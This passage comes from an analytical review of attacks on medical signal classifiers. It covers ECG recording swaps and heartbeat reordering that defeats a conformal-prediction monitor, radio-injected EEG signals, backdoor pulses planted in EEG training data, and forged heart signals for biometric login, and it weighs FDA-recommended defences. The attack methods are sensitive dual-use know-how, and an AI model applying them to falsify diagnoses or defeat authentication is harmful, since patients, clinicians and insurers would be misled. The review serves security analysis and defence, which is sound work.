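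The attacker may also be able to reuse one of the patient's own recordings. In many patients AF comes and goes, so the archive may hold both normal and AF recordings of the same person. An old AF recording with a new date would pass the comparison, and both a classifier and a doctor would read it as AF. Software could detect the swap by looking for exact copies or checking a signed date. Without such checks, a staff member could make the swap in a minute. A perturbation is worth the trouble only if the patient has no recording with the label the attacker wants.

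### Changing the order of genuine heartbeats

Someone who can delay data but not edit it can still attack an ECG monitor by changing the order in which genuine heartbeats reach it. Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) do this in *ConformalShift*, leaving the waveforms, the classifier and the doctors' labels unchanged.

The monitor adds a safety net to an ordinary classifier. It uses conformal prediction, which returns every label that seems plausible instead of only the most likely one. If the classifier gives label $c$ a probability of $p_c$, the monitor includes that label when

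$$1-p_c\le q_c,$$

where $q_c$ is the current threshold for the label. The target in this attack is a ventricular beat, an abnormal beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The classifier has mistaken it for another kind of beat, but the monitor still lists "ventricular" as a possibility. The attacker wants to remove that label from the list.

The thresholds change as doctors confirm the true labels of earlier beats. In the experiments, the ventricular threshold rose by 0.072 for each ventricular beat the monitor had missed and fell by 0.008 for each one it had included. It also drifted slowly back towards its starting value. The attacker can therefore lower the threshold by delaying feedback on missed beats until after the target, or by making feedback on included beats arrive before it.

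In one successful attack, the classifier gave the target beat about a 9 per cent probability of being ventricular, so $1-p_c$ was 0.906. With the beats in their original order, the threshold was 0.959 and the monitor kept the label. Reordering the beats lowered the threshold to 0.880, and the monitor removed the label. The feedback on a single missed beat would account for most of the drop.

Vashagh and Vashagh tested two classifiers built from decision trees, on recordings they had not used to design the attack. The attack removed the label from 4 of 6 suitable beats for the first classifier and 6 of 10 for the second. Random reordering within the same limits succeeded 4 and 12 per cent of the time, so the choice of order mattered. On a second ECG collection, the attack succeeded on 5 of 15 beats for each classifier. These samples are so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval for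 the 4 of 6 result runs from 30 to 90 per cent. When the attacker could move each beat by at most four places instead of eight, success for the first classifier fell to 1 of 6.

To find the best order, the attacker must also replay the monitor's calculations exactly, which requires the classifier's probabilities, the monitor's settings and the labels that doctors will later give. The search covers up to 24 beats before the target, so the attacker would have to hold back the signal for about 24 seconds at a heart rate of 60 beats per minute. The experiments also assume that the correct label for every beat arrives two or four beats later, which is much faster than any doctor could provide it. The success rate could be quite different if labels arrived more slowly and for only some beats.

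The attack hides only one beat at a time, and only a beat that the classifier had already misclassified. It still matters to designers because signing each heartbeat separately would not stop it, since every beat is genuine and its signature would be valid. The monitor would also have to verify a signed time or sequence number and process the beats in that order. Encrypted connections normally number their messages, so the attacker would probably have to reorder the beats before they enter the connection or after they leave it, for example in a queue on a server.

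### What would data protection stop?

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026) describes what the agency wants to see from manufacturers before it allows a device on the US market. It replaced a June 2025 version. The guidance's recommendations are not binding, but the law behind it requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan for vulnerabilities, release patches, and give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. These rules probably don't cover an insurer's fraud-checking software, because it isn't a medical device.

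The guidance recommends that devices verify that incoming data came from a trusted source and that nobody changed it in transit or storage. It warns manufacturers not to rely on a cyclic redundancy check, a short code that software computes from a file to detect accidental errors. An attacker who edits the file can compute a new code. A digital signature doesn't have this weakness, because only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one.

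If the device signs each recording and the classifier's software checks the signature, an intruder on the network or a staff member with access to the archive can't alter the file undetected without the key. Changing one of an ECG's 9,000 numbers by a microvolt would invalidate the signature, so keeping the perturbation small doesn't help an attacker avoid detection.

According to the guidance, such methods verify a recording's integrity but not its validity. A signature shows only that nobody changed the numbers after the device signed them, so malicious firmware can alter the ECG before signing it. The guidance also recommends checking that incoming values fall within safe limits, but a perturbation of a few microvolts would usually pass that check.

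Signatures don't protect the signal between preprocessing and the classifier either, which is where the jamming module sits. Preprocessing changes almost every number in the recording, so the signature no longer matches what the classifier receives. The system has to verify the signature first, then filter and classify the signal in software that the attacker can't modify. The guidance recommends running only software with a valid signature and monitoring it for intrusions while it runs.

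The guidance suggests including a number that the system accepts only once, to stop attackers from resending old messages. That could prevent someone from passing off an old ECG as a live one. It would not help if a staff member attached the old file to an insurance claim and the insurer never checked the number.

### Real incidents and approved products

The incidents that FDA cites as reasons for its guidance were ransomware attacks. WannaCry affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 attack on a German hospital forced it to divert patients. These incidents show that intruders can get into hospital systems and do serious harm there without misleading a classifier.

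The published ECG attacks don't show that the method works on an approved product. Chen and colleagues mention that the FDA has cleared ECG systems from AliveCor and Biofourmis, but they attacked a research network, as did Han and colleagues and Lam and colleagues. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* used real hardware and a human volunteer, but its classifier was also a research model.

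A successful attack on a product could also be hard to recognise. ECG classifiers make mistakes without any attacker, and a wrong label caused by a small perturbation could look like an ordinary error. An investigator would probably need the original recording, or a digital signature that no longer matches the file, to tell the difference.

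## Are attacks through the sensor or the training data more practical?

A disturbance that enters through the electrodes or their wiring becomes part of the recording before the device can sign it, and a backdoor is part of the classifier itself. Neither attack requires breaking into the software that handles the signal, but each requires other access. Radio interference has the strongest results so far: researchers have used it to take over working BCIs from a distance. However, a strong enough radio signal simply replaces the brain signal, and a hardware test of computed ECG perturbations on a living person mostly failed. Backdoors often succeed in simulation, but the attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the signal.

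### False beats in a live ECG

In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues designed "adversarial beats", stored perturbations shorter than one heartbeat, to attack a classifier that labels each heartbeat separately. One version is meant to make the classifier label any heartbeat as supraventricular (an early beat that starts above the heart's lower chambers), and the other as ventricular.

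Working on a live signal imposed several limits on the perturbation. It had to be prepared in advance and be short, because a long one would drift out of step whenever the heart rate changed. Ono and colleagues made it tolerate timing errors by averaging over random shifts, as Chen and colleagues had done, and penalised any frequencies that the ECG filter would remove. The software finds each heartbeat before classifying it and could mistake a tall perturbation for an extra heartbeat, so they also lowered the height limit in steps during optimisation for as long as the attack still succeeded often enough.

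The finished perturbations were still large, at about 19 and 40 per cent of a heartbeat's full height. For the live test, the researchers attached electrodes to a volunteer's chest and wired a signal generator between the electrodes and the recorder. The generator measured the volunteer's heartbeat for a few seconds, scaled copies of the adversarial beat to match, and added them to the signal before the recorder digitised it. Each two-minute trial included 40 injections, and the live results in the table are averages over ten trials.

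| Intended label | Success in digital tests | Successes expected from 40 injections | Extra false beats in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular | 65.4% | 26 | about 5 |
| Ventricular | 56.2% | 22 | about 3 |

Ono and colleagues attributed part of the loss to hardware noise, which distorted the perturbation. The generator also used the average gap between heartbeats to set the length and spacing of the copies, but real gaps vary. For example, if the average gap is 0.80 seconds and the actual gap shortens to 0.76, the fifth copy arrives 0.16 seconds late. A copy that landed on a tall peak also changed the heartbeat's maximum height. That probably mattered because the software rescales every beat to run from 0 to 1, so a taller peak shrinks the rest of the beat.

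The classifier also made errors without any attack, mislabelling about 7.8 per cent of this volunteer's heartbeats as supraventricular, although the volunteer had no heart disorder. At 75 beats a minute, that would be about 12 mislabelled beats in two minutes, more than twice as many as the attack added. Averaging ten trials reduces the role of chance, but all ten used the same person, and the attack might do better or worse on someone else.

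Ono and colleagues describe a fraud that depends on runs of false beats. A single supraventricular beat is usually harmless, but three or four in a row can point to severe stress or heart failure, and a dishonest doctor could use them to justify medication. They argue that a few successes would be enough. But if each injection succeeds independently one time in eight, three in a row succeed only about once in 500 tries. A monitor worn for days would still record some such runs, but an unattacked classifier with a 7.8 per cent error rate would also produce them, in about one of every 2,100 groups of three beats.

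Because even perturbations computed on the victim model worked poorly, Ono and colleagues conclude that the attack needs a hospital insider who has the device and knows the classifier. They also concede that an ECG specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious.

The equipment was cheap, and the researchers think someone with moderate skill could shrink it to fit inside a monitor. But the same person could simply feed the monitor a recording of a real arrhythmia.

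### Taking over an EEG by radio

Radio interference lets an attacker alter an EEG recording without touching the equipment. EEG voltages are tiny, so the amplifier must be very sensitive, and the electrode wires pick up radio waves like an antenna. A radio wave oscillates far too fast to resemble brain activity, but an attacker can make its strength rise and fall at the pace of a brainwave. Because the amplifier's output is not exactly proportional to its input, this slow rise and fall ends up in the recording.

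Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, used this effect to attack research, open-source and consumer EEG devices. They made a virtual keyboard type any character they chose, crashed a drone, and made a meditation program report a false meditative state. According to Bagley and colleagues, the attack worked through walls and from about three metres away. Xu writes in a Harvard student article that distance and obstructions weakened it, so the attacker has to be fairly close.

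This attack meets the delivery requirement better than any digital evasion attack on EEG, because it took over working systems without access to their data or software. Bagley and colleagues note that a strong enough injected signal completely overrides the user's own, so the attacker doesn't need to compute a perturbation. Even a perfect classifier would then type the attacker's letter, because the EEG it received would contain the response for that letter. Adversarial training could not prevent that, but shielding or an interference detector might.

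### How much of the seizure test was physical?

In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) tested radio interference against seizure detectors. They placed EEG electrodes on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity somewhat like a scalp, and transmitted from about a metre away. They then rescaled the recorded interference to match a public EEG dataset from people with and without seizures, and added it to the test recordings in software. They did not test the interference on a person, and because they rescaled it, the results do not show how strong it would be relative to a patient's EEG.

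They tested five conventional classifiers and one neural network on 125 recordings, a fifth of which contained seizures. The injected signals were simple waves or random noise confined to the frequencies of a particular brain rhythm. The table gives accuracy for some of them.

| Classifier | Clean (%) | Simple wave (%) | Noise in a slow rhythm (%) | Noise in a faster rhythm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
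| Logistic regression | 99.2 | 47.2 | 67.2 | 94.4 |
| Support vector machine | 99.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 97.6 |
| Decision tree | 97.6 | 88.0 | 61.6 | 84.8 |
| Random forest | 99.2 | 83.2 | 20.0 | 77.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.8 | 79.2 | 27.2 | 97.6 |
| Convolutional network | 99.2 | 36.8 | 20.0 | 21.6 |

An accuracy of 20 per cent means the classifier labelled every recording a seizure, including the 25 that were. Hossen and colleagues write that the attack could also make a system miss a real seizure, but they leave targeted attacks to future work, and nearly all the errors were false alarms. This is probably because seizures produce unusually strong electrical activity, so adding a strong signal makes ordinary EEG look more like a seizure. Hiding a seizure would require interference that cancels or disguises activity already in the brain, which is much harder from across a room.

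They also describe the method as independent of the model. That is true of noise in the slow rhythm, which harmed all six classifiers. But noise in the faster rhythm barely affected the support vector machine and slightly improved the nearest-neighbour classifier, so an attacker who picked the wrong signal might achieve nothing.

Zhang and Wu's random noise hardly affected EEG networks, but it was far smaller than the EEG. Hossen and colleagues scaled theirs to a range comparable with the EEG, and at that size an attacker doesn't need a gradient to cause errors. However, the disturbance is easy to notice, at least for simple waves, which showed up clearly when the researchers plotted the strength of each frequency. Noise in the same frequency range as a brain rhythm is harder to filter out because the classifier needs the signal at those frequencies.

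### Small perturbations under physical limits

An attacker could try to combine the two approaches by sending a small computed perturbation through the air, but it would be difficult to reproduce accurately. In the watermelon test, the electronics added frequencies even to a plain wave. An attack that overwhelms the EEG can tolerate such distortion, but a small perturbation depends on its exact shape. Ono and colleagues' attack lost most of its success when they sent it over a wire.

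The scalp also limits a physical attacker, because a voltage introduced at one point spreads to neighbouring electrodes. The attacker therefore can't set each channel separately, as a digital attacker can. This could make attacks much less effective, since Liu and colleagues found that an identical signal on every channel did far less damage than separate ones. *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces*, from 2022, modelled the spread when computing perturbations and also required them to look natural. The attacks still succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against EEGNet. Adversarial examples are therefore possible despite the spread, at least on a modelled scalp, but the result doesn't cover the distortion that a transmitter and an amplifier would add.

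The main example from 2025 is *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks*, which adapts the *Brain-Hack* approach to devices that recognise hand gestures from muscle signals (EMG). These signals are 100 to 1,000 times as strong as EEG, so overwhelming them would take far more power. The attack instead uses the network's gradients to design perturbations of 1 to 10 per cent of the EMG's amplitude and delivers them by radio. This comes closest to a digital evasion attack without digital access. But it assumes a white-box attacker, so it doesn't show how to attack an unseen model, and the attacker must also be near the victim. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to do the same to an ECG or EEG classifier.

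An attacker can also change what the user sees, without tampering with the electronics. In preliminary experiments, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022, *Adversarial Stimuli*) found that minor visual disturbances significantly worsened the performance of motor imagery BCIs for all participants, especially under induced stress. The recorded EEG is genuine, so checking the signal's integrity would not reveal the attack. However, the attacker needs control of the screen or the surroundings, and the experiments measured a general loss of performance, not whether an attacker could make the BCI carry out a chosen command.

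### A trigger hidden in the training data

In the backdoor that Meng and colleagues proposed in 2020, the attacker takes $M$ ordinary EEG trials $a_j$, adds a simple repeating pulse $k$ to each, and gives them all the label $y_t$ that the attacker will want later. If these trials get into the developer's training data $D$, the classifier learns from

$$D' = D \cup \{(a_j + k,\; y_t)\}_{j=1}^{M}.$$

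The added trials have only the pulse in common, so the classifier learns to associate it with $y_t$. When the attacker adds the pulse to a new trial, the classifier tends to output $y_t$. It works normally on trials without the pulse, which makes the backdoor hard to find with ordinary accuracy tests.

Adding a pulse to the training data avoids several problems of evasion. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model or a surrogate, since whatever classifier the developer trains can learn the association. The attacker also has nothing to compute during use, and placing the pulse at random times in the training trials means its later timing doesn't matter. The attack also worked when the researchers added the pulse to only 10 to 30 per cent of the channels.

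The table shows the attack success rates that Meng and colleagues reported in 2020 for training sets in which the number of poisoned trials was about 10 per cent of the number of clean ones. Each rate is the share of trials from other classes that the classifier gave the attacker's label when the trials contained the largest pulse tested. The traditional classifiers are not neural networks.

| Task | Classifier | Pulse, ordinary training (%) | Pulse, poisoned training (%) |
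|---|---|---|---|
| Response to an error (ERN) | EEGNet | 8.9 | 90.8 |
| Response to an error (ERN) | DeepCNN | 28.3 | 98.7 |
| Response to an error (ERN) | Traditional | 7.5 | 96.2 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 5.0 | 86.6 |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 4.2 | 81.4 |
| Motor imagery | Traditional | 0.7 | 37.5 |
| P300 | EEGNet | 0.7 | 98.4 |
| P300 | Traditional | 8.1 | 99.5 |

The attack sometimes needed a larger pulse. On motor imagery, the pulse's height was 1.5 times the EEG's standard deviation, and with a pulse a third as high, the success rate against EEGNet fell from 87 to 14 per cent. Poisoning also sometimes lowered accuracy on clean trials enough that a developer might notice. With the smallest pulse on P300, that accuracy fell from 67 to 56 per cent for EEGNet and from 64 to 48 per cent for the traditional classifier.

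In the version published in 2023, Meng and colleagues halved the poisoning rate to 5 per cent, or between 137 and 363 trials depending on the task. They report that poisoning 4 per cent of trials was generally enough for an average success rate of 60 per cent on the error and motor imagery tasks, while poisoning 1 per cent gave a success rate of 80 per cent on P300. All the poisoned trials came from one person's recordings. Someone who contributes to a small study might be able to supply that many. In a collection of 100,000 trials, however, 137 would be about 0.1 per cent, and the researchers tested no rate below 1 per cent.

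Whether this is easier than evasion depends on who the attacker is. Meng and colleagues point out that someone who helps to collect the data or build the classifier could plant the trials without much trouble. An outsider could publish a poisoned dataset and wait for a developer to use it, but would have little control over which product ends up with the backdoor. This approach would not work against a company that trains only on its own recordings.

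The attacker must also deliver the pulse to the victim's signal later. Meng and colleagues suggest using electromagnetic interference near the electrodes, since mains cables already disturb EEG in this way. But they added every pulse to public recordings in software and left the physical version to future work. *Brain-Hack* makes delivery by radio plausible, and a crude pulse should survive distortion better than a computed perturbation. Apparently no one has yet tested the full attack, in which the attacker poisons the training data and then sends a pulse through the air to a person wearing a headset.

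Ordinary use of a BCI may weaken the backdoor, because developers often adjust a classifier with a few trials from each new user. When the researchers did this with 10 per cent of the test trials, the classifier became more accurate and the attack less successful, though it still worked to some extent. Randomly switching off part of the network's internal activity also weakened the attack but slightly reduced accuracy.

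Later backdoors use subtler triggers. Li, Huang and colleagues present one that is both spatial and spectral. Meng and colleagues' 2024 paper on adversarial filtering includes backdoors that they call "very easy to implement", but those filters again require access to the software, which the pulse was meant to avoid.

### Forged heart signals and identity checks

Some systems use a person's heartbeat to verify their identity. An attacker who wants to log in as someone else supplies the entire signal, so they don't have to intercept a patient's recording or preserve a correct diagnosis. This avoids much of the difficulty of digital evasion.

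Krish, Paoletti and colleagues (2024), in *Biosignal Authentication Considered Harmful Today*, use a neural network to turn a victim's pulse, which can be obtained from a video of their face or smartwatch data, into a realistic version of the heart signal an authentication system expects. The network learns to do this without simultaneous recordings of both signals from the victim. Many of the systems they tested accepted a forgery more than half the time within ten attempts.

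In *Cross Signal Attacks Against Cardiovascular Authentication Systems* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues generated ECG and pulse signals with diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. They also extracted pulse signals from videos to attack ECG-based checks. Without knowing the model's internals, they achieved an average success rate of 45 per cent within five attempts across all the algorithms tested.

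If the attempts were independent, a 45 per cent chance over five would mean a chance $p$ per attempt of

$$1-(1-p)^5 = 0.45 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.11.$$

A system that locked the account after three failures would then still admit the attacker about 30 per cent of the time. In practice, the outcomes of attempts against the same person are probably related, so some users may be easy to impersonate and others nearly impossible. Even so, a handful of attempts is far fewer than the tens of thousands of queries that Lam and colleagues needed to change one diagnosis.

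Unlike evasion attacks, these forgeries succeed because the system treats a heart signal as secret when other people can observe or reconstruct it. Their success is therefore little evidence of whether a small change could hide a patient's arrhythmia. The attacker also has to get the forged signal into the system. This may be easy with an app that accepts uploaded data, but to fool a watch that measures the pulse through its own sensor, the attacker needs a physical imitation of the pulse.

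*Know Me by My Pulse* describes such an imitation as far beyond ordinary attackers, because it would take something like an artificial arm that reproduces the victim's blood flow in real time. As defenses, it proposes randomly changing the sensor's light pattern, so that a replay device can't prepare the right response, and checking that each pulse comes with the tiny wrist movements a real one causes. Wang, Lu and colleagues have already tried a simpler imitation, in which a liquid crystal mimics the heartbeat for an optical pulse sensor. *HHK* (2026), a paper on securing body-worn sensors, cites their 2025 article on this physical attack.
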